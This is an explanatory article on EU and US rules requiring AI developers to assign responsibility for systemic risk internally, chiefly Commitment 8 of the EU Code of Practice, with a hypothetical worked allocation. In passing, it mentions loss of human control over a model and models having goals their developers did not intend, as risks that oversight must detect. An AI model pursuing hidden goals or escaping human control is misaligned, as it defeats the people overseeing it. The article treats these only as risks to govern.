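# Legal duties on AI developers to assign responsibility for systemic risk to named people

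## What does it mean for a law to make someone responsible for AI risk?

Under some laws and codes, the developer of a very capable AI model must decide who in the company oversees, manages and checks the risk that the model causes large-scale harm. These provisions are unusual because most AI safety law places duties on the company as a whole, without specifying who inside it is responsible. The most detailed provision is a commitment in a code of practice published in July 2025 by the European Commission, the EU's executive. California and New York have looser rules on the same subject. Outside AI, banking and online safety laws go much further, and a manager named to the regulator can be banned or prosecuted.

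In this area, "responsible" can mean that a company pays the fine, that managing risk is part of a head of research's job, or that a court can convict a named manager.

### The companies that the laws address

The European rules come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. Much of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the well-known chatbots. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

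That chapter puts its duties on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a natural or legal person, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this includes companies outside the EU that place a model on the EU market, so the large American laboratories are providers. A "legal person" is usually a company, and in practice nearly every provider is one. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative within it, but that representative may also be a company. A regulator can therefore have a representative to contact without knowing the name of any individual who manages the risk.

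Two US state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53) and New York's RAISE Act, address "catastrophic risk", a narrower idea than the European "systemic risk". Both apply to a "frontier developer", roughly a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their fuller duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition excludes harms that any ordinary model could cause just as easily. CSET (2025), a research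 centre at Georgetown University, lists help with chemical or biological weapons and the loss of human control over a model among the risks that providers following the Code must always assess.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act instead counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Article 51* text, as consolidated in July 2026, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that total in a little under twelve days.

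A provider can challenge the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will, and may argue in the same notification that the model lacks the presumed capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when the provider hears of the decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so the challenge does not delay them. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

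It is less clear how many companies this covers. In the opening statement of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of part of the Code, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the category to models at the true frontier. This matters for duties about internal organisation because committees and auditors that suit a company with thousands of employees may make no sense in one with forty.

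Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, providers of models with systemic risk have four duties on top of the ordinary ones. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. All four duties fall on "providers", and the article mentions no director, executive or committee. *The EU AI Act’s Silent Impact on Corporate Roles* (Passador, 2025) makes the same criticism of the Act as a whole, that it prescribes what a company must do but not who within the company must do it.

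### The Code and the AI Office

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) addresses part of that gap. Independent experts led the drafting of this voluntary document over nine months, with comments from providers and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk, and its eighth commitment covers how a company assigns responsibility internally.

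A signatory is a provider that has signed the Code or one of its chapters. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, along with smaller firms. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta declined to sign on the ground that the Code restricts innovation. Meta is still subject to the AI Act, and a provider that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

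Each signatory to the safety and security chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework setting out how it assesses systemic risk, what level of risk it will accept, and how it allocates responsibility for the work. The signatory sends the unredacted Framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Legally, references to the AI Office mean the Commission. The Office's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

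### The parts of a company

Understanding rules that allocate responsibility requires some knowledge of how companies work. The board of directors, at the top, is responsible for the company's direction and, in most legal systems, appoints its chief executive. A board committee is a small group of directors who examine one subject, such as audit or risk, in more depth than the full board has time for. Executives run the business from day to day. Internal audit is a team of employees who test whether the company's procedures work. They normally report to the board or one of its committees, because the managers whose work they test might prefer to withhold the findings.

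Large developers are often groups of companies, in which a parent company controls one or more subsidiaries. Google, for example, signed the Code and is a subsidiary of Alphabet. So when a rule refers to "the board", someone has to work out which company's board it means.

Because national company laws differ, the Code defines a company's "management body" by its functions. The body is a corporate organ appointed under national law. In its executive function, it sets strategy and manages the company day to day. In its supervisory function, it oversees the executives' decisions. Large public companies in Germany have a separate board for each function. In the United States, a single board, usually with a majority of outside directors, supervises officers who mostly do not sit on it. The Code allows different people within the management body, or distinct parts of it, to perform the two functions,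 but an American officer who runs research and has no board seat fits this definition awkwardly.

### Four strengths of duty

Provisions on responsibility for AI risk differ most in how close they come to an individual human being. They fall into four strengths.

1. Description. The company must explain how it governs risk, and it chooses the arrangement. SB-53 works this way: a large frontier developer has to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices. A company with an elaborate committee structure and a company with one overworked vice president can both comply, provided that each describes what it has.

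2. Assignment. The company must give defined tasks to particular levels or posts. Commitment 8 of the Code is the main example. One of its provisions concerns the management of systemic risk, which a company can give to executives who also run the work that creates the risk, such as a Head of Research. The company has to fill the role, but it need not tell the public who holds it.

3. Naming. The company must give a regulator the name of a person. The UK Online Safety Act, which regulates online platforms and search services, contains such a power. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demands information from a company, it can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure a proper answer.

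4. Punishment. The law can penalise the named person as well as the company. Under the same British Act, if the company commits an offence by failing to comply with the demand, the manager it named can be guilty of a crime for not having taken all reasonable steps to prevent that offence.

Most AI-specific rules only require developers to describe or assign responsibility for risk. The AI Act allows fines against providers of general-purpose models for breaches, but it has no matching penalty for the executive who held the relevant post. General law still applies to individuals, so a director who lies to investors about a model's safety may commit fraud.

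SB-53 is a binding statute, but on internal governance it requires only a description. The Code requires companies to assign responsibility, which is more demanding, but it applies only to those that chose to sign. Ranking the two on a single scale would therefore be misleading. A single Framework can serve both regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws on both, and its section on risk responsibility covers the definition of roles, the resources behind them and the company's risk culture.

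Assigning responsibility also leaves many questions open. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the Code, examines how Commitment 8 should be interpreted. It focuses on the measure that defines the responsibilities because that measure most needs clarification.

### The reasons for such duties, and the main worry

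One reason for these duties is that when many people share responsibility for a risk, each may assume that someone else will act. Suppose a testing team finds that a new model gives unexpectedly good advice on attacking power grids. The team reports this and assumes that the head of research will decide what to do. The head of research assumes that the release committee will weigh it, but the committee sees only one line about it in a summary. Everyone has acted reasonably, yet the model is released without anyone having decided what to do about the finding. A duty on "the provider" may not prevent this. According to Passador, the AI Act presumes that a company acts as a unit, whereas in real firms responsibility for compliance and oversight is usually split among specialised roles.

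Regulators can have the same problem. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter complained in their 2025 statement that AI Office staff had so many urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for the Office. They proposed giving this task to a dedicated unit, just as Commitment 8 requires companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk.

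The other reason is that regulators need someone to question. Under the Code, a signatory has two days to send an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The report must include the chain of events that led to the disruption. A company that has never decided who manages such risks will spend part of those two days working out whom to ask. Later, an investigator may want to know who saw a test result and what they did about it, and the person who saw it can answer that better than a letter from the legal department can.

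The reasons for making someone responsible for AI risk support duties of different strengths. If the problem is that nobody acts, it may be enough for the developer to assign the task to someone, without telling the regulator who. If someone must be available for questioning, that is a reason to require the developer to name them. Neither reason is enough to justify punishing that person, which also depends on the claim that personal sanctions make managers more careful.

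The main worry is that the duty produces paperwork and, after a disaster, a scapegoat. A developer can comply on paper by appointing a chief risk officer and sending the regulator an organisation chart that includes the officer, without giving the officer a budget, access to the unreleased model or any power to delay a launch. If the model then causes serious harm, the officer is the obvious person to blame and may well have argued for delay, while the executives who set the release date were following the documented process. The Code's drafters seem to have anticipated part of this problem, since Commitment 8 also covers money, staff, information and computing power for the people who hold the roles. Real authority is harder to write into a rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leadership commitment and incentive structures often affect how risk policies operate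 in practice, and an outsider can't see either from an organisation chart.

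## What does Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice require?

Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three parts. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to decide who is responsible for what in managing systemic risk. Measure 8.2 covers the resources those people get. Measure 8.3 covers the company's "risk culture", roughly whether its staff take the risk seriously and can speak up about it. The Code cites Article 55(1) of the AI Act as the legal basis, but nearly all the organisational detail comes from Commitment 8.

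### Four responsibilities and five levels

Measure 8.1 starts with a general duty to define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". These must include risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could teach a beginner to write effective malware. The risk owner must decide what to do about the model, see that it is done, and manage the response if a serious incident follows. Those responsible for support and monitoring help the owner and check that the company's safeguards work. The person responsible for assurance tells the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's process for handling such findings about any of its models is adequate. Those responsible for oversight supervise that whole process. This division resembles the "three lines"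 model, which companies commonly use to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them.

The signatory then allocates these responsibilities across five levels of the organisation:

1. the supervisory side of the management body, or a council or similar body that is suitable and independent
2. the executive side of the management body
3. relevant operational teams
4. internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit department, "if available"
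5. external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, "if available"

The Code lets each company decide which level of the organisation holds each responsibility, according to its governance structure and complexity. On this wording, a company without an audit department need not create one. It must still make someone responsible for assurance, which is defined to include internal assurance in every case and external assurance "as appropriate". The general duty does not specify who could credibly provide assurance in a company with no auditors.

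### The conditions for the presumption

A signatory that wants more certainty can meet four more detailed conditions, one for each responsibility. If it meets all four, the measure is "presumed to be fulfilled". In the table, "board" means the management body in its supervisory function, and "executive" means a member of the management body in its executive function. SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than 250 employees, and SMCs are small mid-caps, the next size up.

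| Responsibility | Who must hold it | Examples in the Code | Rule for SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the board, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Risk committee, audit committee; councils or boards | One board member may hold the primary responsibility |
| Ownership | Suitable executives who also run the core business activities that may create the risk | Head of Research, Head of Product | No relaxation |
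| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, who must not also run those activities | Chief Risk Officer; Vice President, Safety & Security Framework | At least one executive has the task; the rule does not repeat the ban |
| Assurance | A relevant party, with support from internal audit or an equivalent, and from outside assurance as appropriate | Chief Audit Executive, Head of Internal Audit, relevant sub-committee | The board periodically assesses the process itself |

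The oversight committee must belong to the supervisory side of the company. A safety committee made up of the chief executive and several vice presidents would not qualify, because its members would be overseeing their own decisions. Measure 8.1 also allows a "suitable independent body" instead, but it sets no test of independence and does not require the body to have any power over the company, so it is unclear whether an outside advisory council would qualify.

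The ownership condition makes the executives whose work creates the risk its owners, rather than the risk officer. This is probably because a head of research controls the training runs, the staff and the schedule, and so can change the model, while an owner without that control could only ask someone else to act. These executives must also assign narrower responsibilities to operational managers, for example by research domain or product. METR's sample Framework of November 2025 suggests that managers could instead track specific systemic risks, so one manager might follow cyberattack risk across every product.

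The monitoring condition contains the only outright prohibition in Measure 8.1. The executive who monitors the risk "must not also be responsible" for the business activities that could create it. The owner must run such activities, so no one at a large signatory can hold both roles and still meet the presumption. A chief executive can't be the monitor either, at least in an ordinary company where research and products both report to the chief executive. But the condition does not stop a company from making its risk officer report to the head of research, which would weaken the officer's position considerably.

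A risk officer who also runs a safety research team is a harder case. Research is only an example of the activities the ban covers, and the test is whether the work may produce systemic risk. The ban probably doesn't cover a team that develops ways to detect deception in models, but it may well cover one that trains models to be better hackers in order to test defences.

The Code is also unclear about who carries out risk assessments. Its definition of ownership includes managing the assessment process, yet the monitoring condition refers to "conducting risk assessments". In METR's sample, the risk officer conducts the assessments and makes sure the process runs properly, while the head of research or product remains responsible for the risks.

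The assurance condition is the loosest because it specifies who receives the assurance but does not expressly require the provider to be independent of the executives. METR's sample adds this requirement, with a head of internal audit who reports directly to the board and can interview researchers, attend meetings and commission outside audits. The Code would also allow a sub-committee to provide assurance, but if the same committee already oversees the process, it would be both giving and receiving the assurance.

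It is unclear whether a small company's monitor may also run research. The ban on this appears in the general rule, while the sentence on SMEs and SMCs requires only that "at least one individual" among the executives have the task. If the ban applied to them too, that sentence would relax almost nothing, so the Code probably allows a small developer's head of research to be its monitor as well. This reading fits the Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, under which smaller firms should have simplified ways to comply. One person could then be responsible for a risk and for checking their own handling of it. The remaining safeguard would be the board's periodic assessment, which can consist of approving the company's own review of its Framework.

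Even large companies have some flexibility, because they must meet the conditions "as appropriate" for the systemic risks of their models. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a signatory can justify a lighter arrangement only by what the risk requires.

The presumption covers only Measure 8.1. The AI Act gives a much broader presumption of compliance with the law to providers that follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that codes of practice do not carry this benefit and that no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet. So a signatory that meets all four conditions has a strong case that it has fulfilled Measure 8.1,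 but it may still have to show that it complies with Article 55.

### Whether the company has to name anyone

Commitment 8 does not require a signatory to write down anyone's name, but the conditions differ in how closely they tie a task to an individual.

Commitment 8 assigns oversight to "a specific committee", so the company must identify the committee, but responsibility stays with a group. Ownership goes to "suitable members" of the executive, which lets a head of research and a head of product divide the risk between them. Monitoring goes to "at least one member", which comes closest to a single accountable person, although a company may appoint several. Assurance goes to "a relevant party", which can be a sub-committee, but the Code's next sentence refers to "this individual", which looks like a drafting error.

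The looser rule for small companies can make oversight more of an individual responsibility, because an SME may give the task mainly to one director, whereas a large signatory gives it to a committee.

A company can write all of this in terms of posts rather than named people. The August 2025 version of METR's sample Framework does so, offering bracketed options such as "Head of Research" and no space for a personal name. The company still has to know who holds each post, because otherwise it could not tell whether the monitoring executive also runs research. The conditions also require the company to have assigned each task to someone, which would be hard to show if its risk officer left in March and had not been replaced by June.

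### What the AI Office and the public see

The AI Office sees the allocation of responsibility in the unredacted Framework. Under Measure 1.1, the company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The company must then give the AI Office access within five business days. The same five-day limit applies to updates, each of which needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

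The signatory must keep the description up to date. If the company abolishes the post of chief risk officer, the description changes and the AI Office should learn of it. But a Framework that mentions only the post doesn't have to change when the officer resigns and someone else takes over, so the AI Office might not learn of the new officer unless it asks.

The AI Office can ask for evidence under Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to track the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management so that they can show they have followed the Code. They may compile this information on request rather than keep it in one place. Committee minutes and release approvals would be natural evidence, and they usually contain names. It is less clear how long a company must keep them, because the ten-year retention rule comes after a list of technical documents but before the passage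 on decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' safety frameworks with the Code, treats the rule as covering both the technical documents and the records of decisions.

The public may see much less of a company's Framework, because Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary if all its models qualify as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The measure does not specify what the summary must contain, so a company could leave out how it allocates responsibility. EU law also requires the AI Office to protect confidential information that it receives.

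### People, money, information and computing power

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

Computing power is on the list because a risk team needs it to test models. Thorough evaluations involve running a model many times, often with extra tools or training to bring out its full abilities. The research division may want the same chips for its next model, and a risk officer with a large staff budget but no claim on those chips could not do the job.

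Access to information may matter even more, since a board committee usually knows only what executives tell it. METR's November sample lists questions, not found in the Code, that people with risk responsibilities should be able to get answered. Are the company's internal models far more capable than the public knows? Would staff reliably notice if a model had goals the company did not intend? What share of computing power goes to projects that are secret even within the organisation? Could a few employees gain control of very powerful systems with little oversight?

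Commitment 8 sets no figures for resources, such as a minimum number of staff or a percentage of computing power, so a breach would be hard to prove from a budget alone. The AI Office would need evidence from the company's risk work, for example that its Framework promised certain evaluations and the risk team never had enough computing time to run them. Another weakness is that the people who oversee these resources may also approve the budget and schedule for the next model.

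### Risk culture and the limits on retaliation

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that people with risk responsibilities take a "reasoned and balanced approach". The Code gives seven examples of indicators:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the Framework to staff
- people can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk
- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff who assess risk have enough independence to do so without bias
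- anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the Framework
- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find
- the company does not retaliate against people who provide certain information about systemic risk

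These indicators are examples, and the Code joins them with "and/or", so a company that lacks one has not automatically breached the measure. A company can send an annual email about its whistleblower policy whatever its culture is like, but the survey indicator is harder to satisfy because it depends on how staff answer. The indicator on reporting channels is ambiguous, since a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to report a problem.

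The non-retaliation indicator has the most precise wording. It covers "any person", which is broad enough to include contractors as well as employees, and it rules out dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations, hostile working conditions and any other detrimental action, direct or indirect. Protection depends partly on who receives the information. The person must also have acquired the information through work for the signatory, it must concern systemic risks from the signatory's models, and the person must have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The indicator doesn't cover an engineer who reports accounting fraud, though other laws may.

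Whether the indicator protects someone depends mostly on who receives the information, because it covers people "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities. A researcher who sends test results to the AI Office is clearly covered. One who gives them to a journalist probably isn't, although the word "publishing" makes this arguable, because people don't normally publish something to an authority. Both versions of METR's sample follow the narrow reading and mention only sharing information with relevant authorities. Complaints to a manager or the board also fall outside the indicator. The indicators on open challenge and internal channels cover those complaints, but neither expressly forbids retaliation.

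The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, under Article 87 of the Act, and the Code does not change this. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters pointed to the limits of current protections and urged the AI Office to create a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers. They wanted it to accept anonymous messages, set deadlines for replies, and make clear when people may go public or disclose trade secrets.

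METR's November sample goes further on a company's internal rules. It bars non-disclosure agreements that would stop staff from raising concerns about systemic risk, and requires at least monthly updates for anyone who makes a disclosure. Each officer and director would see all disclosures at least quarterly, except any that accuse that person. A company could adopt these rules and still say it was only following the Code, because the Code's indicators are open-ended.

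### The Commission's study of October 2026

The European Commission's study of how to interpret Commitment 8, published on 28 October 2026, also covers what providers should prioritise when they implement the Code. The EU's Publications Office lists one corporate author, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which is the Commission department that contains the AI Office.

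The study applies the usual methods of EU legal interpretation. Literal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation considers the surrounding text and related laws, and teleological interpretation considers the provision's purpose. The study also takes account of two general principles of EU law, proportionality (a burden should not exceed what its purpose requires) and *effet utile* (interpreters should prefer readings that give a provision practical effect).

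The monitoring rule for small companies can be read differently depending on the method of interpretation. Its wording does not repeat the ban on running research, and reading the ban back in would leave the special rule with little practical effect. Proportionality also favours the lighter rule. But the purpose of monitoring supports keeping the ban, because a check by the person who created the risk is weak. The Code provides for purposive interpretation focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so a strict regulator would have some basis for applying the ban.

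After the legal analysis, the study compares the three measures with best practices in other safety-critical industries. It bases its recommendations on the analysis and the comparison, and includes implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The study makes recommendations, which cannot add conditions to the Code or bind a court. Under the Code's recitals, signatories accept that the safety chapter should be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, but the Commission calls the study a report, not guidance. Even so, a signatory that departs from the checklist would be wise to record its reasons, since the department that published the study also contains the regulator.

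### A worked allocation

Quillmere, a hypothetical developer, has 2,000 employees and a model in the systemic-risk category. It is too big to qualify for the relaxations for smaller companies. Its board consists of the chief executive and six outside directors. The chief executive, the head of research, the head of product and the chief risk officer form an executive committee, which in this example counts as the management body in its executive function.

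| Responsibility | Allocation that meets the presumption | Allocation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk committee of three outside directors | The same risk committee |
| Ownership | Head of research for models in development; head of product for released models and incident response | Chief risk officer |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer, who runs neither research nor products | Chief executive |
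| Assurance | A new head of internal audit, with a small team and an outside auditor | An annual letter to the board from the chief risk officer |

In the allocation that meets the presumption, the heads of research and product each pass narrower tasks to the managers below them. Quillmere also has to hire someone to provide assurance. None of its existing executives can sensibly do this, because each either creates the risk or helps to manage it.

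The failing allocation fails three of the four conditions, though it may look stricter because a specialist owns the risk and the chief executive personally monitors it. The chief risk officer does not run the work that creates the risk, so under the presumption they cannot be its owner. The chief executive is responsible for research and products, so they cannot be the monitor. The annual letter is not backed by an internal audit function or equivalent, and its author is assessing their own work.

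Suppose tests show, three weeks before launch, that Quillmere's new model gives beginners real help with malware. Under the failing allocation, the chief risk officer has to deal with the problem but needs the head of product to change the model or move the date. The head of product has a launch target and no formal responsibility for the risk. The chief executive is supposed to check that the process works, but has promised investors the launch date. Under the allocation that meets the presumption, the head of product has to deal with the problem, and the chief risk officer, who has no product to ship, checks the response.

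That is an improvement, but it does not guarantee a good decision. Commitment 8 does not give the risk officer a veto or a right to take a disagreement to the board committee, and it does not specify who approves a release. A separate provision, Measure 4.2, requires the company to base that decision on whether the systemic risks are acceptable, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its comparison. Quillmere could let the chief executive decide alone and still meet the presumption. It would do better to state in its Framework that the risk officer can go directly to the risk committee.

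Even without the presumption, Quillmere could argue that it complies with Measure 8.1 because its unusual allocation still defines clear responsibilities and suits the company. That argument would be hard to make for the annual letter and somewhat easier for a small departure from the conditions. For example, if the head of product resigned and the chief risk officer ran the product division for three months, Quillmere would lose the presumption at once, because the ban has no exception for temporary cover. It might still satisfy the general duty if it meanwhile gave the monitoring task to another executive outside research and products and told the AI Office about the change.

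## Where did the EU wording come from, and how far does it bind?

Commitment 8 took eight months to write, and some of its stricter provisions appeared in one draft but not the next. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected to "un-tested norms" for the models behind tools such as ChatGPT, and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. Negotiators added codes of practice to the AI Act late, in the closed talks that settled its final text. The AI Office chose thirteen unpaid experts to write the first code. They received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

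### Four versions of the commitment

The draft of 14 November 2024 covered internal responsibility in a few lines. Signatories would give executives the responsibility and resources to address systemic risk, and make the board responsible for oversight, for instance through a risk committee. It did not call for a risk officer or an internal auditor. The drafters asked readers whether the rule should vary with the size of the provider and whether it needed more examples.

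Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained a much fuller version. A larger provider would appoint a chief risk officer or equivalent, with a well-staffed risk team. Some of its directors would oversee risk management, and an internal audit function would report directly to them. Those directors would see at least everything the company documented for the authorities. A small provider could rely on one executive and a few directors. The drafters said stakeholders had suggested stronger oversight, including internal audit and a healthy risk culture.

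These details appeared under the heading "Potential Key Performance Indicators". According to the full text of the March 2025 *Third Draft*, some readers took the indicators as compulsory and complained that the commitment was too prescriptive. Others wanted to know which existing standards would count as compliance. The drafters therefore dropped the indicators and introduced the structure that the final Code kept, with four responsibilities, five levels of the organisation and a presumption of compliance for companies that meet set conditions.

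In March, a company could gain that presumption in two ways. It could assign the four responsibilities much as the final Code describes, or it could follow the relevant part of any one of four existing documents: two international risk-management standards, the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, or the three lines model. The second way was far easier because these documents offer general guidance and leave the structure largely to the company. The three lines model even allows the same people to manage and monitor a risk, so a company whose risk officer also ran research could probably have gained the presumption.

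The July text removed that shortcut and leaves only a recital in which signatories recognise that they "may be able to rely on international standards" where those cover the chapter's provisions.

The final text is softer on other points. The March draft required internal audit to be organisationally independent of the executives and to follow industry best practice. The final text dropped both requirements, so a head of internal audit can now report to the chief executive without the company losing the presumption. The March draft had already removed the directors' guaranteed access to everything prepared for the authorities, leaving a general duty to provide "access to information and knowledge". The drafters also replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will".

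In the table, the December entries on the risk officer, oversight and audit come from the optional indicators, while the March and July entries on those subjects are conditions for the presumption.

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk officer | None | Chief risk officer or equivalent | One executive who does not run research or products | At least one such executive |
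| Oversight | Board level, such as a risk committee | Some directors, such as a risk or audit committee | A board committee | A board committee or suitable independent bodies |
| Internal audit | None | Reports directly to the overseeing directors | Independent of the executives | Internal audit or equivalent |
| Existing standards | None | Three lines model | Any one of four is enough | Mentioned in a recital |
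| Risk culture | None | Encouraged | Required | Required |

The March draft also had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risk. The final Code keeps non-retaliation only as one of the indicators of a healthy risk culture in Measure 8.3, and a company can fall short on an indicator without breaching the measure. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) goes too far in describing the final Code as having removed whistleblower protection. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) also goes too far in saying that the final text only refers to the EU whistleblower directive, which probably would not protect staff in the United States. For them, the indicator in Measure 8.3 may be the only European protection.

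Providers had more success in reducing how often they must check themselves. The December draft required them to review the Framework's adequacy at least every six months and to check separately that they were following it. After providers objected to the paperwork, the drafters moved to a yearly review in March and dropped the separate check. The European Commission's final Code keeps the yearly interval, with an earlier review if the provider has reason to doubt its Framework. However, the review must again cover any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them. If a provider's Framework includes a chief risk officer and the post stays empty for six months, the next review should record the vacancy.

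It is harder to find out who asked for the last round of changes. The drafters attached explanatory notes to the December and March drafts but not to the July text. They also signed declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the process until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. Providers had dedicated workshops with the drafters, while most other participants met them only in large plenary sessions. Torchio and Goodger relay a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that this gave industry privileged access. They also report that rightsholders and civil society organisations thought the final Code gave providers too much leeway in deciding how to comply. A provider may have asked for the sentence on audit independence to be removed, but the public record does not show this.

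### The three lines model

The December draft cited the three lines model, and the four responsibilities closely follow it. The model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, which published the current version in 2020.

In a bank, the managers who approve loans are the first line. They take risks in their ordinary work and must manage them. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who advise the lending managers, monitor the loans and object when the bank is taking on too much risk. Internal audit, the third line, checks the other two, and the board oversees all three.

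The Code bases its four responsibilities on a model with three lines. Risk ownership is the first line, support and monitoring the second, and assurance the third. The fourth responsibility, oversight, belongs to the board, which is not one of the three lines.

The Code's drafters separated the first and second lines more firmly than the institute does, by barring the monitoring executive at a large company from running research or products. But they described the second line more mildly. The institute expects it to provide "challenge" as well as support and monitoring, whereas the Code mentions challenge only in its measure on risk culture. A risk officer who helps the head of research complete the risk assessment and never disputes the result therefore fits the Code's description of the role better than the institute's.

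The separation may also have greater drawbacks in an AI company than in a bank. Many people can assess a loan file, but the staff best able to tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous capability may be the researchers who trained it. A risk officer outside the research team needs some of those researchers on staff or has to rely on what the team reports.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

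The drafters could have followed a stricter model, Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. They cited it in December 2024 as an example of the term "management body" but left out most of its safeguards.

Article 41 applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority and resources. The head of that function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and may warn it about risks. The company cannot remove this person without the management body's prior approval, and must give the person's name and contact details to the Commission and to the national regulator where the company is established. The management body must review the company's risk policies at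 least once a year.

Commitment 8 does not require developers to notify the authorities of a name, give the risk officer a direct reporting line or protect the officer against removal. At Quillmere, the hypothetical developer, the chief executive could dismiss the chief risk officer a week before a launch without asking the board. The Code's rules on retaliation might help, but only if the officer had taken information about the risk to the authorities. At a large platform, the chief executive could not dismiss the head of compliance without asking the board.

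The Code reaches further into the company than Article 41, which covers the management body and the second-line compliance staff but does not make a head of research or product the owner of a risk. Some developers come under both regimes. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta run platforms or search engines large enough for Article 41 to apply, so the Commission should already have the name of a compliance head in each group. However, that person's legal task concerns the platform and may have nothing to do with the group's AI models.

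The drafters did not explain why they left these safeguards out. One likely reason is that Article 41 is binding law passed by the EU legislature, while the drafters had to derive Commitment 8 from an article that contains no rules on internal roles.

### From Article 55 to Commitment 8

The drafters based the wording on Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The December draft presented all its governance measures as ways of fulfilling this duty. The March draft also cited recital 114 of the Act, which gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how providers should manage these risks. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU laws but impose no duties themselves.

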